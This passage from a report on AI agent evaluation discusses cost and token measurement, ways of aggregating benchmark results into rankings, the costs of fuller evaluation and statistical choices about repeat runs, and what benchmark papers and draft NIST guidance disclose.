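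Some of these costs may be double the true figure because of the counting error Liu found in HAL's software. Even if only the larger Mind2Web figure was doubled, the true gap would still be more than fourfold, but comparisons between similar costs could change.

Measuring tokens instead of dollars also changes which agents are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the accuracy-and-cost frontier in one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the accuracy-and-tokens frontier in three. It was fairly efficient with tokens, but each token was expensive. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, likewise found that accuracy was related differently to token use than to cost.

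Kapoor and colleagues also compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They state in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but in their detailed results accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36. Even if all 21 were declines, such a split could easily occur by chance if effort made no difference. The result is a good reason to test whether extra reasoning is worth its price, but it is weak evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

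### Token use among tied agents

Cost is most useful for choosing between agents when they are tied on accuracy. Ten agents are tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and six of them record their token use. Dong and colleagues found that the median number of tokens per run differed 7.3-fold among these six. For the four whose cost they could calculate, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The agent with the lowest cost per run used the model with the highest price per token.

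A median doesn't show rare, very long runs, which can make up much of a company's bill. Dong and colleagues also caution that when agents share a scaffold, differences in cost per success mostly reflect token prices and wordiness, not ability.

### Resource consistency

Two agents with the same average cost can differ in how predictable that cost is. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with *resource consistency*. They run each task several times and record resources such as cost, time and the number of calls to the model. For each resource they calculate the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and then

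resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation).

An agent that uses the same resources on every run scores 1. The table applies the formula only to cost, for agents that average $2 per run.

| Standard deviation of cost | Coefficient of variation | Resource consistency |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| $1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| $3 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The last row could describe an agent that spends $1 on nine runs out of ten and $11 on the tenth. A company that allows $3 per task would have to stop the tenth run, losing both the money and the result, or find another $8. The score alone does not show whether the variation comes from many small differences or a few large ones. A high percentile, such as the amount that 95% of runs stay below, is more useful for setting a budget.

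*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that an agent's most expensive run at a problem generally used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which summarises that study, puts the largest difference on a single task at 30-fold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, however, found that the more accurate agents on CORE-Bench were also more consistent in the resources they used.

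### When efficiency should not count

A score that rewards short runs penalises agents for checking their work, because checking takes extra steps. Yet Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not have caused all of that difference. The penalty is hardest to justify when the extra step is a safeguard, such as verifying a customer's identity before paying a refund.

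Not all extra work is careful, however. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* associates expensive runs with repeatedly viewing and editing the same file, and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate level of token use. Hard problems may cause both the high token use and the failures. Evaluators have to read the trajectory to tell useful checking from unproductive backtracking.

Price changes can make a published cost out of date even if the agent stays the same. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would cut its cost per success by the same proportion. Dong and colleagues recommend calculating costs from a dated price list. If testers also publish token counts, readers can recalculate costs at current prices.

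Limits on steps, time or money can also turn a slow success into a failure. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. Players must complete the levels in order, so a stopped agent also loses the chance to play the rest. In a five-level game, an agent that needed six times the baseline on level 1 and then matched people on the other four would score about 94% without the limit and 0 with it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the limit's effect on scores as negligible because such an agent would earn less than 3% of the credit for level 1 anyway, but this leaves out the credit lost on later levels. ARC Prize does not report how often agents lose credit this way. Testers can show such cases by counting runs that reached a limit separately from runs that finished with a wrong result.

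## Combining detailed results into a comparison between systems

The methods described so far can produce a dozen numbers for each agent, including pass rates at several difficulty levels, consistency measures, trajectory grades and costs. A company that wants to buy one agent still has to combine these numbers into a ranking, even if only informally, and how it combines them can determine which agent ranks first.

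### The case for one number

People who rely on benchmarks often have to choose between many systems, with little time to study each one. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that developers use benchmark scores to allocate funding and research effort. Both articles warn that the scores are often unreliable, but companies and developers still have to make these decisions.

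A single number also gives researchers a shared target. In the conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt called benchmarks the keystone that holds the machine-learning community together. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how one neural network's victory on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, started the deep-learning boom in 2012. By contrast, a 1987 speech benchmark showed that leading AI methods did no better than simple statistical ones, which helped dry up interest and funding.

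Progress is harder to follow when evaluations keep changing. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents developers publish with new models, from seven companies. Only a third of the agent results in a typical card were comparable with those for the same company's previous leading model.

Long reports also make it easier to quote selectively. If ten equally good agents compete on twelve unrelated measures, each has a 72% chance of coming first on at least one of them. Most of the developers could then truthfully advertise a first place. A headline measure that everyone agreed on in advance would prevent this.

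### What Hardt claims about rankings

Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that rankings can hold up where exact scores do not. He makes this argument in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and develops it in a book of the same title (Hardt, 2026).

Hardt concludes from evidence in image recognition that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matches their order on ImageNet, which carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

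He accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks, such as gaming and poor transfer to the real world. He also says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to today's multi-task benchmarks for language models. Language models are trained on different data, so a worse model may score higher because its training data included more questions like those on the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates further problems.

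Extra training can correct for differences in how much models have practiced for a benchmark. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The ordinary rankings often contradicted each other, even on benchmarks of similar skills, but the rankings agreed well when the researchers first gave every model the same training for each benchmark. The table of scores also became almost "rank one", which means that multiplying one number per model by one number per benchmark nearly reproduces every score.

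This is good evidence that one number can summarise a language model's potential. But buyers usually get the model without that extra training, and rankings made without it disagreed. There is less evidence about agents. Repairing faulty tasks left the order of agents on Terminal-Bench almost unchanged, but the leading agents on such benchmarks are often statistically tied, so a stable overall order does not show which of them is best.

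### How the choice of average decides the winner

Suppose an uneven agent has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three tasks, and an even agent has 0.65 on all three. The table compares the two agents under five rules. The *geometric mean* is the cube root of the product of the three probabilities. The *harmonic mean* is 3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of those probabilities.

| Rule | Uneven agent | Even agent | When the rule fits |
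|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | The user needs one attempt at a task chosen at random |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.65 | All three tasks must succeed at the first attempt |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | 0.65 | The user retries each task until it succeeds |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.65 | The user cares about a typical task |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.65 | The user must plan for the worst task |

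The uneven agent does better on the arithmetic mean and the median, and the even agent does better on the rest. Each result is correct for some purpose. The uneven agent completes all three tasks at the first attempt 24% of the time, compared with 27% for the even agent. If the user retries each task until it succeeds, the uneven agent needs an average of 1.85 attempts per task and the even agent needs 1.54.

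The harmonic mean is sensitive to very low values, and it falls to zero if there is a single task that the agent never solves. SWE-fficiency's official score failed to separate its models because of this sensitivity.

### Trimmed means and performance profiles

An arithmetic mean can depend too heavily on a few extreme scores. In deep reinforcement learning, where researchers tested systems on video games, one enormous score could dominate the average. In 2021, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

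Trimming works badly for pass-or-fail results. If a tester applied the interquartile mean to individual runs scored 0 or 1, any agent that passed at least 75% of them would score 100%, because all its failures would fall in the discarded bottom quarter.

A *performance profile* shows a curve instead of one average. Dolan and Moré proposed it in 2002 for comparing optimisation software. The tester divides each program's time on a problem by the fastest program's time on that problem. Each program's curve shows the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, for every τ from 1 upwards. The table gives times for two invented agents.

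| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | Failed |
| Slow agent | 20 min | 25 min | 60 min | 40 min |

The quick agent's curve starts at 75%, because it was fastest on three of the four tasks, and stays there because it failed the fourth. The slow agent's curve starts at 25% and rises to 50% at τ = 1.25 and 100% at τ = 2. The curves cross, so which agent is better depends on how much delay a user will accept.

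Because the ratios depend on the fastest time, adding another agent can change the comparison between the first two. Suppose a third agent takes 8, 10, 25 and 15 minutes. At τ = 2, the quick agent stays at 75% but the slow agent falls from 100% to 0%, although neither agent's times have changed.

Agarwal and colleagues used a version without this weakness, which plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. For the uneven and even agents, the same plot shows the share of tasks whose success probability is above each level. Between 0.3 and 0.65, the even agent leads, with 100% of its tasks above the level compared with 67% for the uneven agent. Between 0.65 and 0.9, the uneven agent leads, with 67% compared with zero. If one agent's curve were never below the other's, that agent would do at least as well under all five rules in the earlier table. The choice of rule can reverse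 the result only when the curves cross.

### Comparing agents without weights

Readers can also rule out some agents without averaging different measures. The Pareto frontier, which is useful for comparing accuracy with cost, extends to any number of measures. An agent is excluded if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

With many measures, this rule may exclude very few agents. If two agents' results on different measures are unrelated, one agent beats the other on both of two measures half the time, and on all three of three measures a quarter of the time. With twelve measures, one beats the other on all of them in about one of every 2,000 comparisons. Real measures usually overlap, which weakens the effect, but a lucky result on one measure can still keep a poor agent on the frontier.

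Another approach is to set a minimum for each measure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require certain levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into regular use, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. They add that requirements should be stricter when nobody reviews the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

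Minimums stop an agent from making up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. However, they can reject agents whose true success rate is slightly above the minimum. Suppose a company requires at least three successes in five runs at each of three tasks. The even agent, with a true success probability of 0.65, would meet this requirement only 45% of the time. Several agents or none may qualify, so the buyer also needs a further rule, such as choosing the cheapest that qualifies.

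### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Benchmark makers can also rank the systems on each task and then count those rankings as votes. *Vote’n’Rank* (2023) applies several voting rules and reports that they are more robust than the mean and can handle missing scores.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply this theorem to benchmarks that rank models by *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that each model wins. They show, with an example of nine tasks, that adding a model to such a benchmark can change the order of the models already there, which violates one of Arrow's conditions.

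| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Model 4 does not change the order of the original three on any task, but model 2 beats it nine times and model 1 only six. Model 2 therefore takes the lead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17, but its own rankings give 16.)

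Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable real benchmarks are. They define *diversity* as how much the order of the models differs between tasks, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for no agreement. *Sensitivity* is how much the overall ranking can change while the order on each task stays the same.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers with random labels. This brings the models' scores on a task closer together without reordering them, so the task has less influence on the average. A program searched for the combination of changes that disrupted the ranking most. The table shows three of the results, and its last column gives the furthest any model moved in the ranking, as a share of the furthest possible move.

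| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by swapped pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move. The weights given to tasks hardly matter if every task ranks the systems in the same order, but they decide the result if the orders differ. A benchmark that covers many skills therefore gives users more information but has a less stable overall ranking.

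These figures describe the worst case, where random labels could replace up to 99% of a task's answers. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the share of model pairs that swapped order on OpenLLM fell to 13%, though one model could still move 45% of the maximum possible distance in the ranking.

For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of models, then searched for weaker models whose addition would disrupt that ranking. In more than half of the benchmarks, a leading model moved at least half of the possible distance. Seven of the eleven are image-generation tests with 26 models each, so the top fifth has only about five models, and half the distance is two places. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61 for swapped pairs.

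In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which voting works. They treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters and compared each pair of models by majority. On the logic questions in one benchmark, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so there was no overall winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

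Cycles cannot occur if the models can be ordered along a line, such as from small to large, so that each measure's ratings peak at one point and fall with distance from it. With three models, such an order exists whenever at least one model is not last on any measure. In the logic example, each model is last on one measure, so no such order exists. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the condition held in every subject for 1,426 of them, or 41%. Benchmark makers can check for it before they publish a majority ranking.

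### Averaging reliability but not safety

Rabanser and colleagues criticise evaluations that rely on one number, yet the headline chart in their reliability study plots a single score for each model:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. Robustness is the average of performance under tool faults, changed environments and rephrased instructions. Predictability is the Brier score alone, which compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. Because these three scores count equally toward the total, the Brier score makes up a third of it and outcome consistency a ninth. A company that mainly wanted the same result every time might reverse those weights.

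The average can also hide a weakness. An agent that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 on three dimensions ties with one that scores 0.8 on all three. The average hides uneven progress too. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than before, while their consistency had improved little. The average combines these two changes into a small overall gain.

They keep safety out of the composite so that it cannot hide a rare disaster, but their safety score has a similar problem:

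safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits one serious violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations in four of 100 tasks. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, which distinguishes these two agents. For agents with both minor and serious violations, counts at each level of severity are clearer, and the researchers publish these for τ-bench.

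The composite therefore recreates part of the problem that Rabanser and colleagues criticise. They limit the damage by publishing the separate measures, acknowledging that their choices are subjective and advising users to look at the measures that matter for their own work. Readers can break this score into its components, which they cannot do with a lone pass rate. The composite is reasonable for plotting a broad trend but a poor basis for choosing an agent.

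### Exchange rates between quality and cost

Dong and colleagues propose reporting results in a fixed order instead of combining them. They first report the share of runs that pass the validity check, with agents grouped into tiers, and then the average quality score. They keep cost on a separate axis and use a chart to show which agents are on the Pareto frontier for quality and cost.

Anyone who claims that an agent leads on quality and cost combined must state the exchange rates at which the lead holds. The exchange rate, λ, is the number of doublings of quality a user would require to accept one doubling of cost. These invented cases compare one agent with a rival.

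| Agent compared with its rival | Its lead holds when |
|---|---|
| Twice the quality at four times the cost | λ is below 0.5 |
| Four times the quality at twice the cost | λ is below 2 |
| Twice the quality at the same cost | Always |

When Dong and colleagues combined quality and cost on ALE-Bench, raising the rate λ from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 pairs of neighbouring models. Among newer models, the combined ranking had a correlation of −0.35 with the models' contest ratings, so it tended to place better contestants lower. They conclude that such a composite ranks models by cost rather than quality.

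Reporting a range of rates avoids imposing one user's preferences on everyone, but the quality score is still an equally weighted mean over tasks, so the choice of tasks and averaging rule can affect it. Rates based on doublings may also be hard for a buyer to use, because going from one cent to two rarely matters, while going from $100 to $200 often does.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the buyer can use the dollar value of a success instead. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time at $2 per run, and another succeeds 60% of the time at $0.50. If failures cost nothing beyond the price of the run, the first agent's extra 20 percentage points of success justify the extra $1.50 only when a success is worth more than $7.50. A company that values each success at $50 should choose the first agent, and one that values it at $5 should choose the second.

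## What fuller evaluation costs, and how much is published

The 21,730 runs for HAL, an agent leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Five times as many runs would have cost about $200,000. Fuller evaluation also adds labor costs, because people need to time the tasks, check the graders and remove private information from trajectories before publication.

### The price of a run

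A team that tests a single agent pays much less than HAL did. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800, so running every task five times would cost about $4,000. Some agents cost far more. The paper's 242 tests, each of one agent on one benchmark, cost about $46,000 in total, which averages $190 per test, or about $1,500 for eight.

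Longer tasks and newer models have widened the range of prices. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested agents that operate robots. Its cost in the table excludes more than 28,000 GPU hours, which would add $56,000 at $2 an hour.

| Evaluation | Cost | Runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 | 21,730 | $1.84 |
| *Toward Agentic Robotics* | over $120,000 | over 55,000 | about $2.20 |
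| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol | $600 | 330 | $1.80 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | $3,300 | 330 | $10 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at high effort | $18,817 | 55 | $342 |

Five rounds of the last evaluation would cost about $94,000 for one model at one setting, which helps explain why ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Tasks have grown longer and models reason more, and gains in efficiency per token have not kept up.

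### A bill for one agent

Suppose a team tests one agent on 100 tasks. Each run costs $2 and produces 115,000 tokens, the average in HAL's logs. An LLM judge costs $2 per million tokens it reads, and human graders cost $60 an hour. The altered conditions are rephrased instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool faults.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at each task | 100 runs | $200 |
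| Four more runs at each task | 400 runs | $800 |
| Three altered conditions, five runs at each task | 1,500 runs | $3,000 |
| An LLM judge reads every trajectory | 230 million tokens | $460 |
| Two people label the same 100 trajectories, 15 minutes each | 50 hours | $3,000 |
| One person checks 500 trajectories for private data, 3 minutes each | 25 hours | $1,500 |
| Storage | about 1 gigabyte | under $1 a year |
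| **Total** | | **about $8,960** |

The full evaluation costs 45 times as much as a single pass. Half of the money pays for people's time and a third for the altered conditions, while storage costs almost nothing. For an agent that costs $10 per run, the total would be about $25,000, with 80% of it spent on the runs.

The table leaves out the cost of difficulty labels. If three people each spend an hour on every task, timing the tasks costs another $18,000, twice as much as everything else. The benchmark's makers pay this once, and the labels can be reused for every later agent. Testers can't reuse the judge's validation as freely, because a judge may make more mistakes on some agents than on others.

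The 20 rounds in this bill are close to the number researchers have run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study, reports over 500 benchmark runs for 14 models. That is about 36 runs per model, or 18 on each of the study's two benchmarks if the researchers divided them evenly.

### How many times to run each task

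A team with a fixed budget has to choose between running its tasks more often and adding new ones. Suppose that each new task costs *a* to create and check, and each run costs *c*. With M tasks and N runs at each, the evaluation costs M(a + cN). Let B be the between-task variance and W the within-task variance. The variance of the score, as an estimate for similar tasks, is then (B + W/N)/M. Since the budget pays for M = budget/(a + cN) tasks, this variance is proportional to

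(B + W/N)(a + cN) = aB + cW + cBN + aW/N.

Only the last two terms depend on N. One grows with N and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best N = √(aW / cB).

With W = 0.10, B = 0.12, a = $50 and c = $2, the best number of runs per task is 4.6, or about five. The table shows what a $6,000 budget would buy.

| Runs per task | Tasks the budget covers | Standard error of the score |
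|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 111 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 85 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 66 | 4.4 points |

Any number of runs from two to ten gives a result within 0.2 points of the best, so a team needs only rough estimates of the two variances.

When new tasks cost nothing to add, the formula gives zero runs per task, so the best feasible choice is to run as many tasks as possible once each. A tester using an existing benchmark is in this position until the tasks run out. After that, the tester can pay only for repeat runs, which reduce the run-to-run part of the error. Sharing tasks among agents also lowers the best number of runs per task. If ten agents will attempt every task, each task costs $5 per agent to add, and the best number falls to between one and two.

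Comparing two agents on the same tasks requires more repeats, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Suppose the difference between two agents has a between-task variance of 0.04 and a within-task variance of 0.20, and one run of each agent costs $4 together. If new tasks still cost $50, it is best to run each agent about eight times per task.

This advice applies to estimating an average over a population of tasks, and is poor for measuring how reliable an agent is at each task. A single run per task cannot distinguish the invented agents A and B. Even five runs give little information about one task, since an agent with a 90% chance of success passes all five 59% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is above 90%, a tester needs 29 successes in a row, which costs $58 per task at $2 per run. Showing that it is above 99% takes 299 successes in a row, which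 costs $598.

### Shorter tests

Testers can save money by leaving out tasks whose results they can predict. In item response theory, a task with discrimination *a* and success probability P adds

a²P(1 − P)

to the precision of the ability estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. A task on which the agent has an even chance adds 0.25 if its discrimination is 1, and a task it passes 90% of the time adds 0.09. Thirty tasks of the first sort are therefore worth 83 of the second.

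An *adaptive test* uses this by choosing each task based on the results so far. It starts with a task of medium difficulty, estimates the agent's ability from the result, picks a task with difficulty close to that estimate and repeats until the standard error is small enough. This can take a long time with agents because the runs are consecutive. Thirty runs at Terminal-Bench 4.0's limit of eight hours would take ten days, whereas testers can run a fixed set of tasks all at once. Testers can compromise by choosing tasks in batches.

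A simpler approach is to pick one subset of tasks and give it to every agent. For an agent that passes 70% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a random 50 would estimate its full score with a standard error of about 6 points. Choosing the subset by difficulty can be much more precise. The 164 tasks there that some of the leading agents solve and others fail would reproduce every difference between those agents' scores with a third of the runs.

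Such a subset is reliable only if new agents resemble old ones. It would give the wrong score to an agent that failed some of the 285 tasks the leaders all solve, or solved some of the 51 they all fail. Testers could check a random 60 of the 285, but even if the agent passed them all, it might still fail about 12 of the other 225. Those failures would lower its full benchmark score by 2.4 points, more than the gap between most neighbours at the top.

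Measured results support using shorter tests to rank systems more than to estimate their exact scores. According to *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of how to choose coding agents on a budget, earlier researchers found subsets that preserve the order of a leaderboard. But the order can look well preserved overall even when the leaders have changed places, although the order among the leaders is mostly noise. Predicting individual results is harder, and Ai2's item response estimates were wrong about a fifth of the time.

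Agent evaluations also provide less data to learn from. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that HAL's results cover only 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds per benchmark, which limits how reliably they can be used to select tasks. A subset that works for those scaffolds may fail for a new one. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

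### Repeating only the close comparisons

Repeated runs are most useful where two agents are nearly tied. Suppose ten agents are tested on SWE-bench Verified, and the top two are about two points apart while the other eight are at least ten points behind them. Bjarnason and colleagues' formula gives nine rounds for each of the top two and one for each of the others, for a total of 26 rounds. Running all ten agents nine times would take 90.

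This method has two statistical risks. If testers check for a significant difference after every round and stop when they find one, they are more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. With five checks at the usual 5% threshold, two equally good agents have about a 14% chance of appearing different. Testers can avoid this by using a stricter threshold at each check, such as 1% for five checks. The second risk is that a good agent with an unlucky first round may never be retested, so the rule for repeats needs a generous margin.

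Some close comparisons cost more to settle than they are worth. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* treats the choice of an agent as a decision under a limited budget, which also has to pay for the chosen agent's future work. Detecting a one-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified takes 36 rounds of each, which would cost $72,000 at $2 per run. If a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month and values each success at $10, one extra point is worth $100 a month. The test would take 60 years to pay for itself, so the company would do better to choose the cheaper agent.

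### Whether reading logs is better value than more runs

Researchers can answer new questions by reading existing trajectories, without new runs. Masters and colleagues reanalysed published logs from COPRA, an agent that proves mathematical theorems, and found that longer searches succeeded less often, which the original paper had not reported. They had only a selection of COPRA's logs, so the pattern may not hold for all its runs. Harder theorems probably caused both the longer searches and the failures.

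The price of having a language model read full trajectories depends mostly on which model is the judge. HAL's published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. At September 2025 prices, reading them all once would have cost $250 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $37,500 with Claude Opus 4.1. The higher figure is nearly as much as the runs themselves cost. Both figures exclude the judge's output and the human labels needed to validate the judge.

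Evaluators can arguably learn more from log analysis than from spending the same money on extra runs. Four more runs of each of 50 tasks might lower the standard error by about a point. On τ-bench Airline, log analysis corrected errors that more runs would only have repeated. Liu's reading of the logs raised one scaffold's pass rate by 13 points, and an audit by Kirgis and colleagues nearly doubled the average pass^5.

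These cases became known because the benchmark had serious faults, so they exaggerate the advantage. On a sound benchmark, a reader might find nothing in the logs that changes the score. Logs from single runs also can't show whether an agent would succeed again, and rare behaviour may not appear in them. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in 100 runs and 99% in 500. Kirgis and colleagues used repeated runs to find suspicious tasks.

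None of these studies compared the results of spending the same amount on reading logs and on repeating runs. Still, it is fairly clear that a team should read a sample of logs from the first round before paying for four more, because a broken grader would make the extra runs useless.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Outsiders can do much of this work if evaluators publish enough. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and it was still unclear which one to cite after an afternoon of reading.

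They then examined twelve well-known papers, eight on agent benchmarks and four on older sets of separate questions. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it identified five things:

- the benchmark, including its version and grader
- the scaffold and environment
- the model's settings
- the cost
- the reasons for failures

The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what its runs had cost or fully identified the software environment it had used.

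Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe papers that test only part of a benchmark without saying so, usually because running all of it would cost too much. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on that many tasks can cost thousands of dollars per model. A reader who doesn't know which tasks the researchers left out cannot tell whether they chose an easy subset.

The audit is small, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass. For two of the agent papers, on OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor could read only the abstract and the code repository, and so would have missed any cost figures in the body of the paper. Some marks depend on debatable rules. The original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its scaffold because it tested models without one, but another auditor might have left that field out of the paper's average. The audited papers are also older, and newer leaderboards such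 as HAL and Terminal-Bench 4.0 do publish costs.

A published cost can still be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* recalculated the cost of one 50-task HAL run as $41.76, while the leaderboard listed $489.29. The difference came from how the software priced text that the provider had stored from earlier steps.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked reporting on a much larger scale, gathering more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt or temperature. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the developer supplied none of these details and the outsider supplied 16.6% of them.

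The 96.5% figure somewhat overstates the problem, since one missing setting is enough to count and the database may lack details that a developer published elsewhere. It is more worrying that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so most published scores have never had an independent check. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

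### Rollout cards and OpenEval

Masters and colleagues' audit of 50 code repositories suggests that scores disagree partly because repositories treat failed or skipped runs differently. None of the repositories reported these runs beside the score. Of the 51 scoring methods assessed (one repository had two), 11 counted serious failures as ordinary results, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 9 recorded them away from the score. The audit also found 37 cases in which two programs gave different success rates, costs or times for comparable evidence. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same language model scored 63.7% with one program and 48.8% with another.

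Researchers have proposed that evaluators publish a *rollout card* with every result. It contains the trajectories, the rule used to turn them into a score and a list of what that rule leaves out. For example, if a score uses only each run's final answer, the list would include crashed runs and elapsed time. Anyone could then apply a different rule to the same runs. Evaluators who can't release everything would state on the card what is missing and why.

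Rollout cards need evaluators to adopt them, but Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have generally not taken up documentation that requires them to fill in new forms. Masters and colleagues try to reduce the work with software that converts existing records, and they have published 21 examples. Reuel and colleagues go further and extract the details automatically from what evaluators already publish, but their method can't recover anything evaluators left out. By their measure, the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have.

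Publishing only the result for each task is easier. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that this should be the default. To show that it is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks. That is about 65 responses per item, enough for a rough estimate of most items' difficulty.

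Such data can expose bad questions that an average hides. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives three examples from MMLU. Models' results on one question had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on the rest of the test. The correlation was close to zero for another question and −0.45 for a third, a possible sign of a faulty answer key.

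A table of item results is enough to calculate standard errors, compare agents in pairs and estimate difficulty. It can't show whether an agent cheated or whether the grader ran, so agent evaluations need the trajectories as well.

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the closest thing to an official standard in the United States. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. According to NIST, the practices are preliminary and voluntary, and cover agents as well as language models.

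NIST's draft mentions most of the methods that a fuller report needs, but mainly as options. It advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's comment. It separates run-to-run variation from variation between test items, treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft also asks evaluators to publish confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

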